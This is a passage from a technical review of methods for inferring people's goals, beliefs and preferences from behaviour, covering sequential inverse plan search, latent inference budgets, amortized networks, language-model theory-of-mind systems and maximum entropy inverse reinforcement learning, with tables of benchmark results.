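The observer thus plans only as far as the behavior has gone, plus any steps remaining in each particle's current plan. SIPS also avoids the penalty that Rainforth and colleagues found for nested sampling. The random search is part of the agent, so the observer needs only an average over the plans the search might produce. That average enters the calculation linearly, so one sampled plan per particle is enough.

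### Two particles in a maze

The main test environment is a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three colored gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so wasting one can put a gem permanently out of reach.

In one test, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. It then uses its only key on the first of the blue gem's doors and gets stuck.

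Suppose SIPS has two particles with equal weights, one for red and one for blue, and both plans begin with fetching the nearest key. (The details of the plans are invented.) While the agent fetches that key, both plans match its position at every step, so the weights stay equal and the planner doesn't run.

Both plans end at the key, and the planner extends them. The red particle's new plan turns in at the red door, and the blue particle's plan continues along the corridor. The agent walks past the red door. SIPS allows for a little noise in the observed position, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a prediction that is one square off multiplies a particle's weight by $e^{-8}$, or about 1/3,000. The red particle's normalized weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.0003, and a copy of the blue particle will probably replace it at the next resampling.

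The blue particle's plan runs out near the first blue door. Suppose its next budget is 12 states. The heuristic measures the distance to the gem as if the doors weren't there, so the search goes straight through the first door and stops before finding that the next one needs another key. The real agent then opens the first door, as this plan predicts, and the particle keeps its weight. The blue gem is now out of reach, but this doesn't affect the inference, because the weight depends only on whether a short search could have led the agent here.

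The actual run used 30 particles for each gem. SIPS converged on blue when the agent turned toward the first door, two steps before using up the key. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with value iteration and the Boltzmann rule, still gave red the highest probability after the key was gone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method. It went back to giving all three gems equal odds, including red, which it had already ruled out.

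### Speed and accuracy in four domains

The speed tests covered this maze and three other domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. Block Words is the spelling task with five possible words, and Intrusion Detection has 20 possible attacks on up to ten servers. Ordinary value iteration often failed to converge even after a million iterations, so the Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL) baseline instead updated randomly chosen states, with 250,000 updates in the three larger domains. All times are in seconds, and the averages per step include a share of the start-up time.

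| Domain | States | Start-up, SIPS | Start-up, BIRL | Average per step, SIPS | Average per step, BIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 125 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | about $10^5$ | 3.3 | 3,326 | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block Words | about $10^5$ | 20.8 | 687 | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion Detection | about $10^{30}$ | 375 | 18,038 | 28.0 | 1,069 |

In the maze, SIPS starts a thousand times faster. In Taxi, it is about 16 times slower per step, because completely solving a problem with 125 states takes very little time. A full solution also makes later steps faster, because the observer only has to look up the answer. In the maze, each further step takes BIRL 0.12 seconds and SIPS 0.70 seconds, so BIRL would catch up after about 5,700 steps in the same maze, but the test walks had a few dozen steps at most.

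The two programs ran in different languages on different computers, so the number of states they visited is a fairer measure than running time. In the maze, SIPS visited 2,099 states and BIRL visited 250,000. In Intrusion Detection, SIPS visited 13,321 and BIRL again visited 250,000. Even that many weren't enough for BIRL. After 55 minutes of computation in the maze, it still gave each gem a probability of one third, as it had at the start.

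Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore added a stronger baseline, an oracle version of BIRL that is given in advance the states the agents will visit and computes values only for those. No real observer could have this information while watching, but the baseline shows how accurate the Boltzmann model is when the planning works. The next table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path.

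| Domain | SIPS | BIRL | Oracle BIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block Words | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The plan-recognition method was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains. It ranked the true goal first every time except on imperfect walks in the maze, where it did so 83% of the time and SIPS 70%. But it took up to 30 times as long per step, because it computes a new optimal plan to every goal after every move. These averages also don't show the main advantage of SIPS, since most of the domains don't allow irreversible failures.

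SIPS could also be far too confident. On imperfect attacks in Intrusion Detection, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 and ranked it first in 80% of cases. The spread of the results shows that it was almost certain every time and wrong in a fifth of the cases. These tests used only ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation, so SIPS could not recover the true goal once resampling had removed all of that goal's particles.

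Eight pilot participants (five, according to the supplement) judged the agent's goal in ten walks through the maze, six of which were clumsy or failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the oracle baseline. The two methods also differ when an agent turns back without getting stuck. In one walk, the agent unlocks a door and then returns for a second key that it needs only for the blue gem. People and SIPS switch to the blue gem as the likely goal, while the Boltzmann model treats the return as a series of slips and continues to favor the yellow gem.

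A second small study tests more directly whether the method recovers what people want. Five participants received goals from the experimenters and made their own moves in the maze and in Block Words. Three quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the assigned goal first in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the word puzzles. Five participants provide only preliminary evidence, but the inferences could be checked against known goals, unlike those from the hand-drawn paths in the earlier studies.

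### Misspelled words and dropped blocks

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more types of mistake. The agent can carry out an action it didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and it can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. For example, someone who wants to spell *pear* might stack the blocks to read *paer*. The Boltzmann model then assigns more probability to *reap*, which takes fewer moves to reach from *paer*, while people and the extended model still favor *pear*.

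The researchers compared the model with the judgments of 18 people in the maze and 27 in Block Words, and found correlations of 0.87 and 0.86. Both were higher than the correlations for the Boltzmann model or for versions of the model with one type of mistake removed. But the Boltzmann model did slightly better on maze walks where the agent took only a few false steps. It also did well on shortsighted plans in Block Words, probably because the agent could undo the damage in one or two moves. Random noise therefore adequately explains brief mistakes, but not lasting ones.

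People noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the flawed maze walks they were asked about and 70% of the flawed word puzzles. But they correctly identified unplanned actions only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues take this to mean that people don't need to consciously recognize a mistake to infer the right goal.

Modeling the extra types of mistake required handwritten rules and more computation. The rule that scrambles letters, for example, works for words but can't be applied to the maze. The researchers used 100 particles per goal and averaged ten runs, compared with ten particles in the earlier speed tests. They note that their model doesn't cover time inconsistency, a bias that others have modeled and the subject of the 2016 model.

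### Hundreds of possible words

SIPS in its original form needs a list of goals and starts with particles for each of them. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, asked how the cost grows with the length of that list. They used a newer version of the agent, which has a policy instead of a fixed plan. At each step, a search limited to $B$ iterations updates the estimated costs of the actions near the current state, and the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule. For $G$ goals and $T$ steps, exact inference then takes time proportional to

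$$G \times B \times T$$

Unlike the earlier count for value iteration, this one doesn't include the number of states, but it still includes the number of hypotheses, $G$. In their version of Block Words, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, and 9 to 11 blocks gave between 145 and 807 words. With a budget of 100 and a dozen moves, 807 words require nearly a million search iterations.

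The remedy was to use a simple model of letter sequences to propose goals, which are words that would complete the letters already stacked. If the agent has put *i* on top of *nk*, the model might propose *pink*. Inverse planning then checks the proposal against everything the agent has done. If the agent next puts *t* on top of *p*, *pink* becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take the *t* off again to use the *p*. The algorithm makes a few proposals at every step, corrects their weights for how likely each was to be proposed, and resamples.

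| Method | Seconds per observed action | Average probability of the true word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.15 |
| Proposals and inverse planning, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Proposals and inverse planning, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Proposals alone, 2 particles | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

An approximation can do better than exact inference here because the exact answer is only as accurate as the assumed agent and word frequencies, and the researchers designed the 16 puzzles by hand. The two-particle results also vary a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.05 for 50 particles.

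A hundred people played the same game. The two-particle version matched their guesses best, with an overlap of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for exact inference. Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44, so the model leaves some of human guessing unexplained. When the word was *chump*, most people didn't think of it until the last move, and the two-particle sampler also missed it until then. Exact inference had given it a noticeable probability one judgment earlier. An observer who samples goals can miss an unusual one, and unusual goals may matter a great deal to someone trying to learn what people value.

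### Instructions and beliefs

An assistant can often learn more from what a person says than from watching them for longer. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) combines both kinds of evidence in an assistant called CLIPS. It uses limited search to simulate what a person with each possible goal would plan, and a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say what the person said. If the person asks for "a red key" and there are three, CLIPS can infer which one they need.

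In the maze, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 when CLIPS used only the person's words and 0.31 when it used only their actions. Human raters averaged 0.67. In some of these problems, no observer could have told the goals apart.

A person who asks for help is thinking about what the helper will do, so modeling that person could have required the nested reasoning of the Zoe and Ali example again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the person makes one joint plan for both parties and expects the assistant to do its part, so a single planner is enough. They returned to enumerating the possible goals, which was feasible with four gems or, in a simulated household, 6 to 12 tasks. They acknowledge that enumeration becomes infeasible when there are too many goals, plans and commands.

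Later models also infer beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models an observer who infers both what an agent wants and what it thinks is true, using the estimated cost of a plan that starts from the state the agent believes it is in. This avoids the enormous table of beliefs that exact POMDP planning needs. But an agent that plans as if its current belief were correct has no reason to check whether a café is open, so this approach is a poor model of people who check before deciding.

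The programs have also become much faster. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) reports that SIPS processes 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, whereas in the 2020 tests each additional action took between 0.7 and 7 seconds. Zhi-Xuan's MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), describes the method as faster than real time and able to handle hundreds of goals. The computation needed for planning is no longer much of an obstacle when the observer knows the environment and has a good heuristic, and the person being observed is trying to reach a definite end state.

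### Which biases fit a short search

This speed depends on assuming that the person plans very little, which lets the observer plan very little too. If the real person thinks further ahead, the observer needs a larger planning budget and more computation. In the word game, larger budgets generally made the inferences more accurate and closer to people's. A version of exact inference with a more careful search raised the average probability of the true word from 0.15 to 0.19, but took five times as long.

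The researchers also have to supply the heuristic and the typical budget, though later work on latent inference budgets infers from behavior how much a person plans. In one of the 2020 tests, SIPS's success rate in Block Words fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a much cruder heuristic than the one SIPS was given. Most of that drop was due to the agents' erratic behavior, since SIPS did no better when given the right heuristic.

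Some of the biases from the 2016 work would fit this framework. John, the hiker who imagines ten climbs and never thinks of the accident, would fit because a particle can include his few imagined climbs just as it includes a short search. Alice, the Naive discounter, wouldn't be hard to add either. At each step she heads for whichever restaurant currently seems best, so the observer needs little more than her distance to each one, and replanning would reproduce her change of mind beside the donut store. SIPS can't represent her, because its agents pursue one goal and have no competing rewards. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) comes closer, with agents who weigh the reward of each goal against the cost of the shortest path to it, but it doesn't include hyperbolic discounting.

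Beth is harder to model. She avoids the donut store because she correctly predicts what she would do if she got there, and that prediction depends on her choices at every later step of the route. The observer therefore has to look as far ahead as she does. On a large map, a search that stops after 38 states may never reach the donut store, and the modeled Beth would then behave as if she had no foresight.

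Distorted attitudes to risk are also a problem, because someone who gives too much weight to small dangers is averaging over possible outcomes, while A\* returns a single path on which every action works as expected. All the experiments with SIPS used deterministic environments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing A\* with a planner that samples possible outcomes, which would add computation to every particle.

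Some failures have nothing to do with search. A person who smokes every day and regrets each cigarette doesn't need to examine 38 states to see that abstaining would serve the goal of quitting. An agent with that goal would find the right action however small its search budget. Even if it had a 5% chance of an unplanned action each day, as in the model of Alanqary and colleagues, thirty straight days of smoking would have a probability of about $10^{-39}$. The observer would therefore conclude, as the Boltzmann observer did, that the person wants to smoke.

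## Reusing and learning the computation: shared search, trained networks and language models

The researchers who built SIPS had to choose how far ahead the modeled person typically plans. An observer who doesn't know this depth can infer it too, but running a separate search for every depth would multiply the computation again. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) showed that a single search can cover all the depths. Other researchers avoid repeated planning by training a network on simulated agents or by using a language model for part of the computation.

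### One search for every depth

The method of Jacob and colleagues works with *anytime algorithms*, which can be interrupted at any point and still give a usable answer. Such an algorithm passes through a series of states $f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_B$. Each step from one state to the next takes a fixed amount of computation, and any state is enough to choose an action. Value iteration on a given map is one example, since every sweep takes the same amount of work and every row of the T-maze table is a usable set of values.

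Suppose a person's planning budget $b$ can be anything from 1 to $B$ steps, with probability $P(b)$. The probability of an action is then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} P(b)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, f_b)$$

The last term requires $f_B$, which the algorithm can reach only by passing through all the earlier states. Those states provide everything the other terms need, so the whole sum takes no more planning than its last term. For budgets from 1 to 20, a shared search takes 20 steps instead of the 210 that separate searches would take.

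In the T-maze, suppose a person at square 3 wants the library and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. They go right with probability 0.33 if they plan with the values from the first sweep, 0.58 with those from the second, and 0.79 with those from the third. An observer who thought the three depths equally likely, and then saw the person go right, would give the depths probabilities of 0.20, 0.34 and 0.46. Three sweeps are enough to compute all of these numbers.

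Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in mazes with five exits, each with a reward that the observer had to infer. The simulated people looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and judged the squares they could reach with a formula that ignores walls. The model recovered the five depths almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted noise level and 16% for a model that always looked 20 steps ahead.

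These conditions were favorable because the researchers tested the model on behavior it had generated. The Boltzmann baseline was also very weak, since guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. The baseline rated each first step by the best exit it could lead to, ignoring distance, so it may often have had no basis for preferring one direction.

The differences were much smaller with human data. In one game, a speaker sees three colors and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" because a listener who took "purple" literally could choose a different patch. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player, as in the example of Zoe and Ali. The researchers used data from 948 games and fitted a separate budget distribution for each level of player skill. The budget model identified the right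 color 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they grouped the games by difficulty instead, the budget model scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann version 83.5%. A model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%, so including that reasoning made little difference in either version.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on promising moves. With budgets fitted to players' ratings, the model predicted 44.17% of human moves. An earlier approach, which varies how strongly the search favors less explored moves, predicted 43.77%, and a network that imitated human moves without search predicted 42.06%.

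The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players and for games with more time per move. In the color game, speakers in the weakest pairs seemed to be entirely literal, while those in stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. The method can therefore measure a real limit on people's planning. But both human tests used games with a known objective, so only the simulated maze tested whether the method can infer rewards and planning depth together.

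Sharing a search also helps only with biases that correspond to different stages of one computation. In the online book's chocolate example, an observer could probably score all 126 shortsighted agents with 21 searches, one for each possible value of chocolate. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't allow this, because agents with $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ assign different values from the start, so neither agent's plan is an unfinished version of the other's.

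### Training a network on simulated agents

Amortized inference trains a network once so that each later inference takes little computation. An early example is *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues. According to *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), the 2018 network learned to predict several classes of agents with different preferences and policies. It could then predict a new agent's probable behavior after observing only a few of its actions. The network replaces the planner completely, and the observer doesn't score any hypotheses.

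Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, kept the planner but used it less. Their network generates a few likely hypotheses from the observed behavior, and the planner scores only those. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handled proposed words similarly in their spelling game, but Jha, Le and colleagues get their proposals from a network trained on simulated behavior.

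In the first test, Alice and Bob move around a 20-by-20 grid with ten colored blocks. Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, which gives 45 possible goals. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, so there are 90 combinations of goals. The observer has to work out whether Bob is helping or hindering, but Bob doesn't know which blocks Alice wants. If he carries a block away from her, he could be sabotaging her, or he may have misjudged her goal. The observer must therefore consider what Bob believes about Alice.

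With only 6 of the 90 combinations, the method was about as accurate as exact inference, even though the network's best guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time (chance would be about 2%). The network only has to narrow the search, because the planner checks its proposals. As a rough calculation, if each proposal has a 17% chance of being right, six proposals include the right goal about two thirds of the time, while six random ones include it about one time in eight.

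The second test was a road intersection where drivers can't see every car. They honk if they infer that another driver hasn't noticed a danger. The observer had to predict each driver's next action, and with nine hypotheses it was almost as accurate as exact inference with 72. Jha and colleagues also trained a network like Rabinowitz's on this task, without a planner. Its accuracy fell sharply as the cars got close to one another, and it never correctly predicted a honk.

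These results correspond to 15 and 8 times fewer hypotheses, but Jha and colleagues didn't report running times. The savings could be larger with more layers of reasoning, which they leave to future work. In the earlier example with ten possibilities at each of four layers, keeping only two per layer would reduce 10,000 combinations to 16. But training the networks also required writing planners for the simulated agents and running them to generate data. The researchers trained the networks one layer at a time, so that each network could help generate data for the next one faster.

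Networks can also shorten the search itself. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search over sequences of its own and a person's actions. At a point $h$ in the tree, the search explores the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\, \pi(a \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(h,a')}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried each action, and $\pi$ is the network's estimate of how promising the action is. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. With $c = 1$, an untried action with $\pi = 0.1$ gets a bonus of 1 after 100 tries of other actions. Once the search has tried it nine times, the bonus falls to about 0.1. The network also estimates the value of what lies beyond the end of the tree, so the search can stop early. The system alternates between acting with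 this search and training the network on the results.

The method still runs a planner, but the designer can control how much computation it uses by choosing the number of simulations. The search can be short because the network has already learned from earlier searches. This approach is designed to choose helpful actions, which doesn't require a readable description of the person's values or biases.

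### Asking a language model how a person would act

A language model can provide hypotheses and likelihoods without training on simulated agents. In Gelpí and colleagues' system, the model first lists possible preferences, then estimates at each step how likely a person with each preference would be to take each available action. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule. The model's estimates replace $\pi_g$, the policy that a planner would otherwise compute for each goal.

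They tested this on a task similar to the restaurant maps of Evans and colleagues. A person leaves a room where they can see a Chinese restaurant, walks toward a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. Using GPT-4o and a list of 20 hypotheses, the system gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave 1.2%, which is below the 5% that an even split across the hypotheses would give. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%.

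In a larger set of ten walks, the system's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact, handwritten Bayesian model. The researchers did not collect human judgments for these walks, so the correlation measures only how well the system reproduces that model. Smaller language models did better when they estimated only the likelihoods and a program did the arithmetic.

Another test had no fixed list of actions. Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but three times she eats something else because she is ill or has little choice. The system gave a probability of 37.1% to the two correct preferences, compared with 4.7% for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that Alice likes plain food. The test didn't require anyone to write a planner for office lunches, which would have been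 a lot of work with the methods of 2016.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of what to include in the model. The system starts with a few variables, such as what the person saw and believes. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or looks further back in time, with a small penalty for each addition. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. The first model gives even odds on whether she believes the roses are fresh. The system then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of starting to arrange the roses. These make it more likely that she believes the roses are fresh, because she probably wouldn't start arranging roses she knew were damaged.

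Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o on its own. A version with hand-chosen variables reached 82.7%, so automating that choice lost little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, and that the system needs many calls to the language model. The computation goes into generating text instead of planning, but it still grows with the number of hypotheses.

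Keeping fewer hypotheses limits this computation. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) used only four at a time, written in ordinary language, and updated them in a loop modeled on particle methods. A language model rates how well each hypothesis explains the latest action, using six options from "very likely" to "very unlikely". With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy on stories about true and false beliefs rose from 59.5% to 76.0%.

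In a benchmark about people looking for objects at home, the method improved answers about beliefs for all four language models tested but reduced accuracy on goals, which matter more for learning what people want. GPT-4o's accuracy on goals fell from 39.8% to 37.8%, whereas asking it to reason step by step raised it to 56.1%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76.5% on the whole benchmark, compared with at most 69.0% for GPT-4o with the new method. Newer language models may therefore need less help of this kind. All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier.

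### Language models that write the program

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* instead uses the language model to turn a description of a situation into formal rules for the environment and a model of the agent. An extended version of SIPS then does the planning and inference. This system, called LIRAS, spares researchers from modeling each new situation by hand, but it still has to run a planner.

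The researchers compared LIRAS with people's judgments of agents choosing among food trucks and of astronauts crossing different kinds of terrain. They also tested a version that wrote the same formal models but used the language model for the inference. The table gives correlations with average human judgments.

| What people judged | LIRAS | LIRAS without a planner | OpenAI o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
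| What the agent believed | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Which food truck it wanted | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| How much it valued a package | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| How costly it found the terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

The planner clearly mattered here. The version without it had the same description of the situation, but its answers were mostly unrelated to people's. However, that version used a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the much stronger o3 matched or beat LIRAS in a few cases.

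LIRAS could also adapt to new rules. In one maze, an agent picks up a key, and people think it probably wants gem B, because keys work only once and another key was more convenient for gem A. When the instructions say that keys are reusable, people consider A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern, rating A and B about equally likely when keys worked only once and favoring B when they were reusable. An observer with a handwritten model would have to edit the program for each rule change.

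*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes the planner. Its system, ROTE, prompts a language model to write 30 short Python programs that might produce the observed behavior, such as "patrol the edge of the room clockwise". ROTE gives more weight to programs that better predict what the agent did. The programs are deterministic, so ROTE allows a small probability $\varepsilon$ of error at each step. With six possible actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a program that predicts 18 of 20 steps correctly gets about 90,000 times the weight of one that predicts 15, if both started with equal weight.

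ROTE is slower than a plain language model for a single prediction because it has to write programs first. Rerunning the programs takes almost no computation, so over many steps ROTE uses far less than methods that call the language model each time. The next table shows the share of actions each method predicted correctly, using its best result across the language models tested.

| Behavior | ROTE | Plain language model | AutoToM | Random guess |
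| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Simulated household robots, next step | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

AutoToM's results in the last two rows are no better than guessing, which reflects the language models used more than inverse planning. Jha and colleagues used three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM scored zero with two of them. Zhang and colleagues had used the larger GPT-4o.

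The people in the second row acted out simple routines the researchers had given them. ROTE predicted their next actions about as well as other people did. It was better than people at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, and worse at predicting tasks with a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner.

ROTE predicts only actions. A program with the rule "smoke every day" would fit the smoker's behavior perfectly but wouldn't show whether they want to smoke, so it would avoid the Boltzmann observer's false conclusion only by drawing none about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that returns the same walk for any reward function similarly describes what a person does without showing what they want.

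### What the trained models assume about people

A network that replaces the planner still keeps the planner's assumptions. Jha and colleagues (2023) trained their networks to match exact inference under a particular model of the agents, so even a network that matched it perfectly would reproduce that model's mistakes. For example, a network trained on simulated smokers who follow the Boltzmann rule would misjudge the regretful smoker just as the Boltzmann observer did. Correcting this would require simulating different smokers and retraining the network.

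The network's errors can also grow when behavior is unlike its training data. In the driving task, the method was trained on three attentive drivers and still did better than the alternatives when the researchers added a fourth car or made one driver inattentive. But in those tests the planner was checking the network's proposals. A network that answers directly has no such check, and even a planner can't recover a hypothesis that the network never proposes.

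Language models learn about people mostly from human writing, which includes many accounts of temptation and regret, so their likelihoods don't have to follow the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a language model estimates that a smoker who wants to quit has a 90% chance of smoking on a given day, and that one who is happy to smoke has a 95% chance. After thirty days of smoking, the odds that the person is happy to smoke would be only about 5 to 1, which is much more sensible than the Boltzmann rule's figure of about $10^{26}$ to 1. However, the estimate doesn't separate impatience from habit or any other cause, and nobody can inspect the assumptions behind it as they could with a handwritten planner. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that language models may suggest stereotyped hypotheses.

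The systems differ in where their assumptions come from and in what they infer:

| System | Source of the assumptions about behavior | What it infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent inference budgets | A search algorithm chosen by researchers | Rewards and depth of planning |
| Jha and colleagues' 2023 networks | Simulated agents with handwritten planners | Goals and beliefs |
| Gelpí and colleagues | A language model's estimates | Preferences and beliefs |
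| AutoToM | A language model's estimates | Goals, beliefs and what the person saw |
| Kim and colleagues | A language model's estimates | Mainly beliefs |
| LIRAS | Boltzmann-rational agents | Goals, beliefs, rewards and costs |
| ROTE | Programs written by a language model | Actions only |

Only the latent inference budget method explicitly estimates a bias in how people plan, namely limited foresight. Several of the others can detect false beliefs, so they cover the ignorance, but not the inconsistency, of the agents that Evans and colleagues describe. None of them has a variable for temptation or a discount rate.

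Part of the reason may be a difference between fields. In their introduction to the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) write that cognitive scientists treat bias as evidence of how the mind works, while engineers treat it as an error to correct. They think engineers should pay more attention to the advantages of bias, including the computation it saves when people predict one another.

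Amortized inference could greatly reduce the computation needed to use bias models, because training needs only a sample of the possible agents. On the 14-by-14 grid, simulating a million ordinary agents takes about a minute and a half, while enumerating all $10^{12}$ agents with twelve unknowns takes nearly three years. A network trained on a sample that included biased agents might learn to estimate discount rates along with goals. Researchers would still have to write the biased planners and decide how many agents of each type to simulate, which acts as a prior. If two types of agent always behave identically, the network can at best reproduce their proportions in the training data.

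## Value learning methods that took the planner out of the loop

A network trained on simulated agents still depends on a planner for its training data. Many researchers in value learning looked instead for a likelihood they could evaluate without planning. Scoring one candidate reward function required a pass over the road map of a whole city in 2008, but only two short sums by 2017.

### Adding up every route

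Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records to learn what taxi drivers care about. Their model gives a complete route $\zeta$ with total reward $R(\zeta)$ the probability

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}$$

The partition function $Z$ adds up the same exponential for every route the driver could have taken, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average behavior. This one has the highest entropy, so it assumes no other preferences among routes.

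The formula is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole routes instead of single moves, and the two versions can give different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them start on the same road. A driver who chooses one road at a time takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model gives all three the same probability.

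The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of highway and the number of hard left turns. Ziebart and colleagues found the weights by gradient ascent, and the gradient for each weight is simple:

$$\text{average count in the real trips} \;-\; \text{average count the model expects}$$

If drivers make two left turns per trip and the current weights predict three, the gradient is −1, and the algorithm makes left turns less attractive. Each step adjusts all 22 weights together. The observer gets a single best estimate of the weights, with no probabilities for the alternatives.

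The two left turns come straight from the GPS records, but the three come from a planner. A backward pass starts at the destination and works out the value of every road segment. It resembles value iteration with a smooth version of the maximum, which Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, write as

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{k} \ln \sum_a e^{k\,Q(s,a)}$$

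where $k$ plays the role of $\beta$. A forward pass then follows a simulated driver from the starting point and adds up how often they would use each segment.

The map of Pittsburgh had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. If the longest trips cover 300 segments, the two passes take roughly 540 million operations, which is about half a second at a billion operations a second. Each destination needs its own passes, and there were about 1,850 training trips, so adjusting the weights once could take a quarter of an hour. Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

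The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the actual route on 53% of the test trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route and 50% for a model that applied the Boltzmann rule to single moves.

### Estimating the sum from samples

A planning pass requires a known map, and a robot arm doesn't have one. Nobody can list the states of seven moving joints, and the robot may not know how an object will react when it touches it. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the maximum entropy model but estimated $Z$ from $M$ sampled movements:

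$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $\tau_j$ is a sampled movement and $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the robot's current policy would produce it. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some movements more often than others.

The estimate of $Z$ is only good if the policy samples the movements that contribute most to it. Suppose one of 100 possible movements has $e^R = 1{,}000$ and the other 99 have $e^R = 1$, so $Z$ is 1,099. Five movements picked uniformly at random will miss the best one 95% of the time, and the estimate is then 100. If the policy already picks the best movement half the time, five samples will most often contain it two or three times, giving an estimate of 919 or 1,279.

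Finn and colleagues therefore alternated between improving the reward and improving the policy. After the robot makes a few movements, the algorithm adjusts the reward using all the samples so far, then updates the policy one step toward doing better under the new reward. Earlier methods solved for the best policy each time they changed the reward.

They tested it on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot learned to place a dish in a rack with 100% success, and to pour almonds into a cup with 85% success. An earlier sampling method, which didn't adapt its samples, managed 0% and 10%. (A reward function that the researchers had written by hand made the robot so aggressive that it cracked a plate.)

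The learned reward worked less well than the learned behavior. When Finn and colleagues kept the reward fixed and trained a new policy for new cup positions, pouring succeeded only 34% of the time. They point out that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. This is fine for pouring almonds, but someone who wants to know what people value needs the reward.

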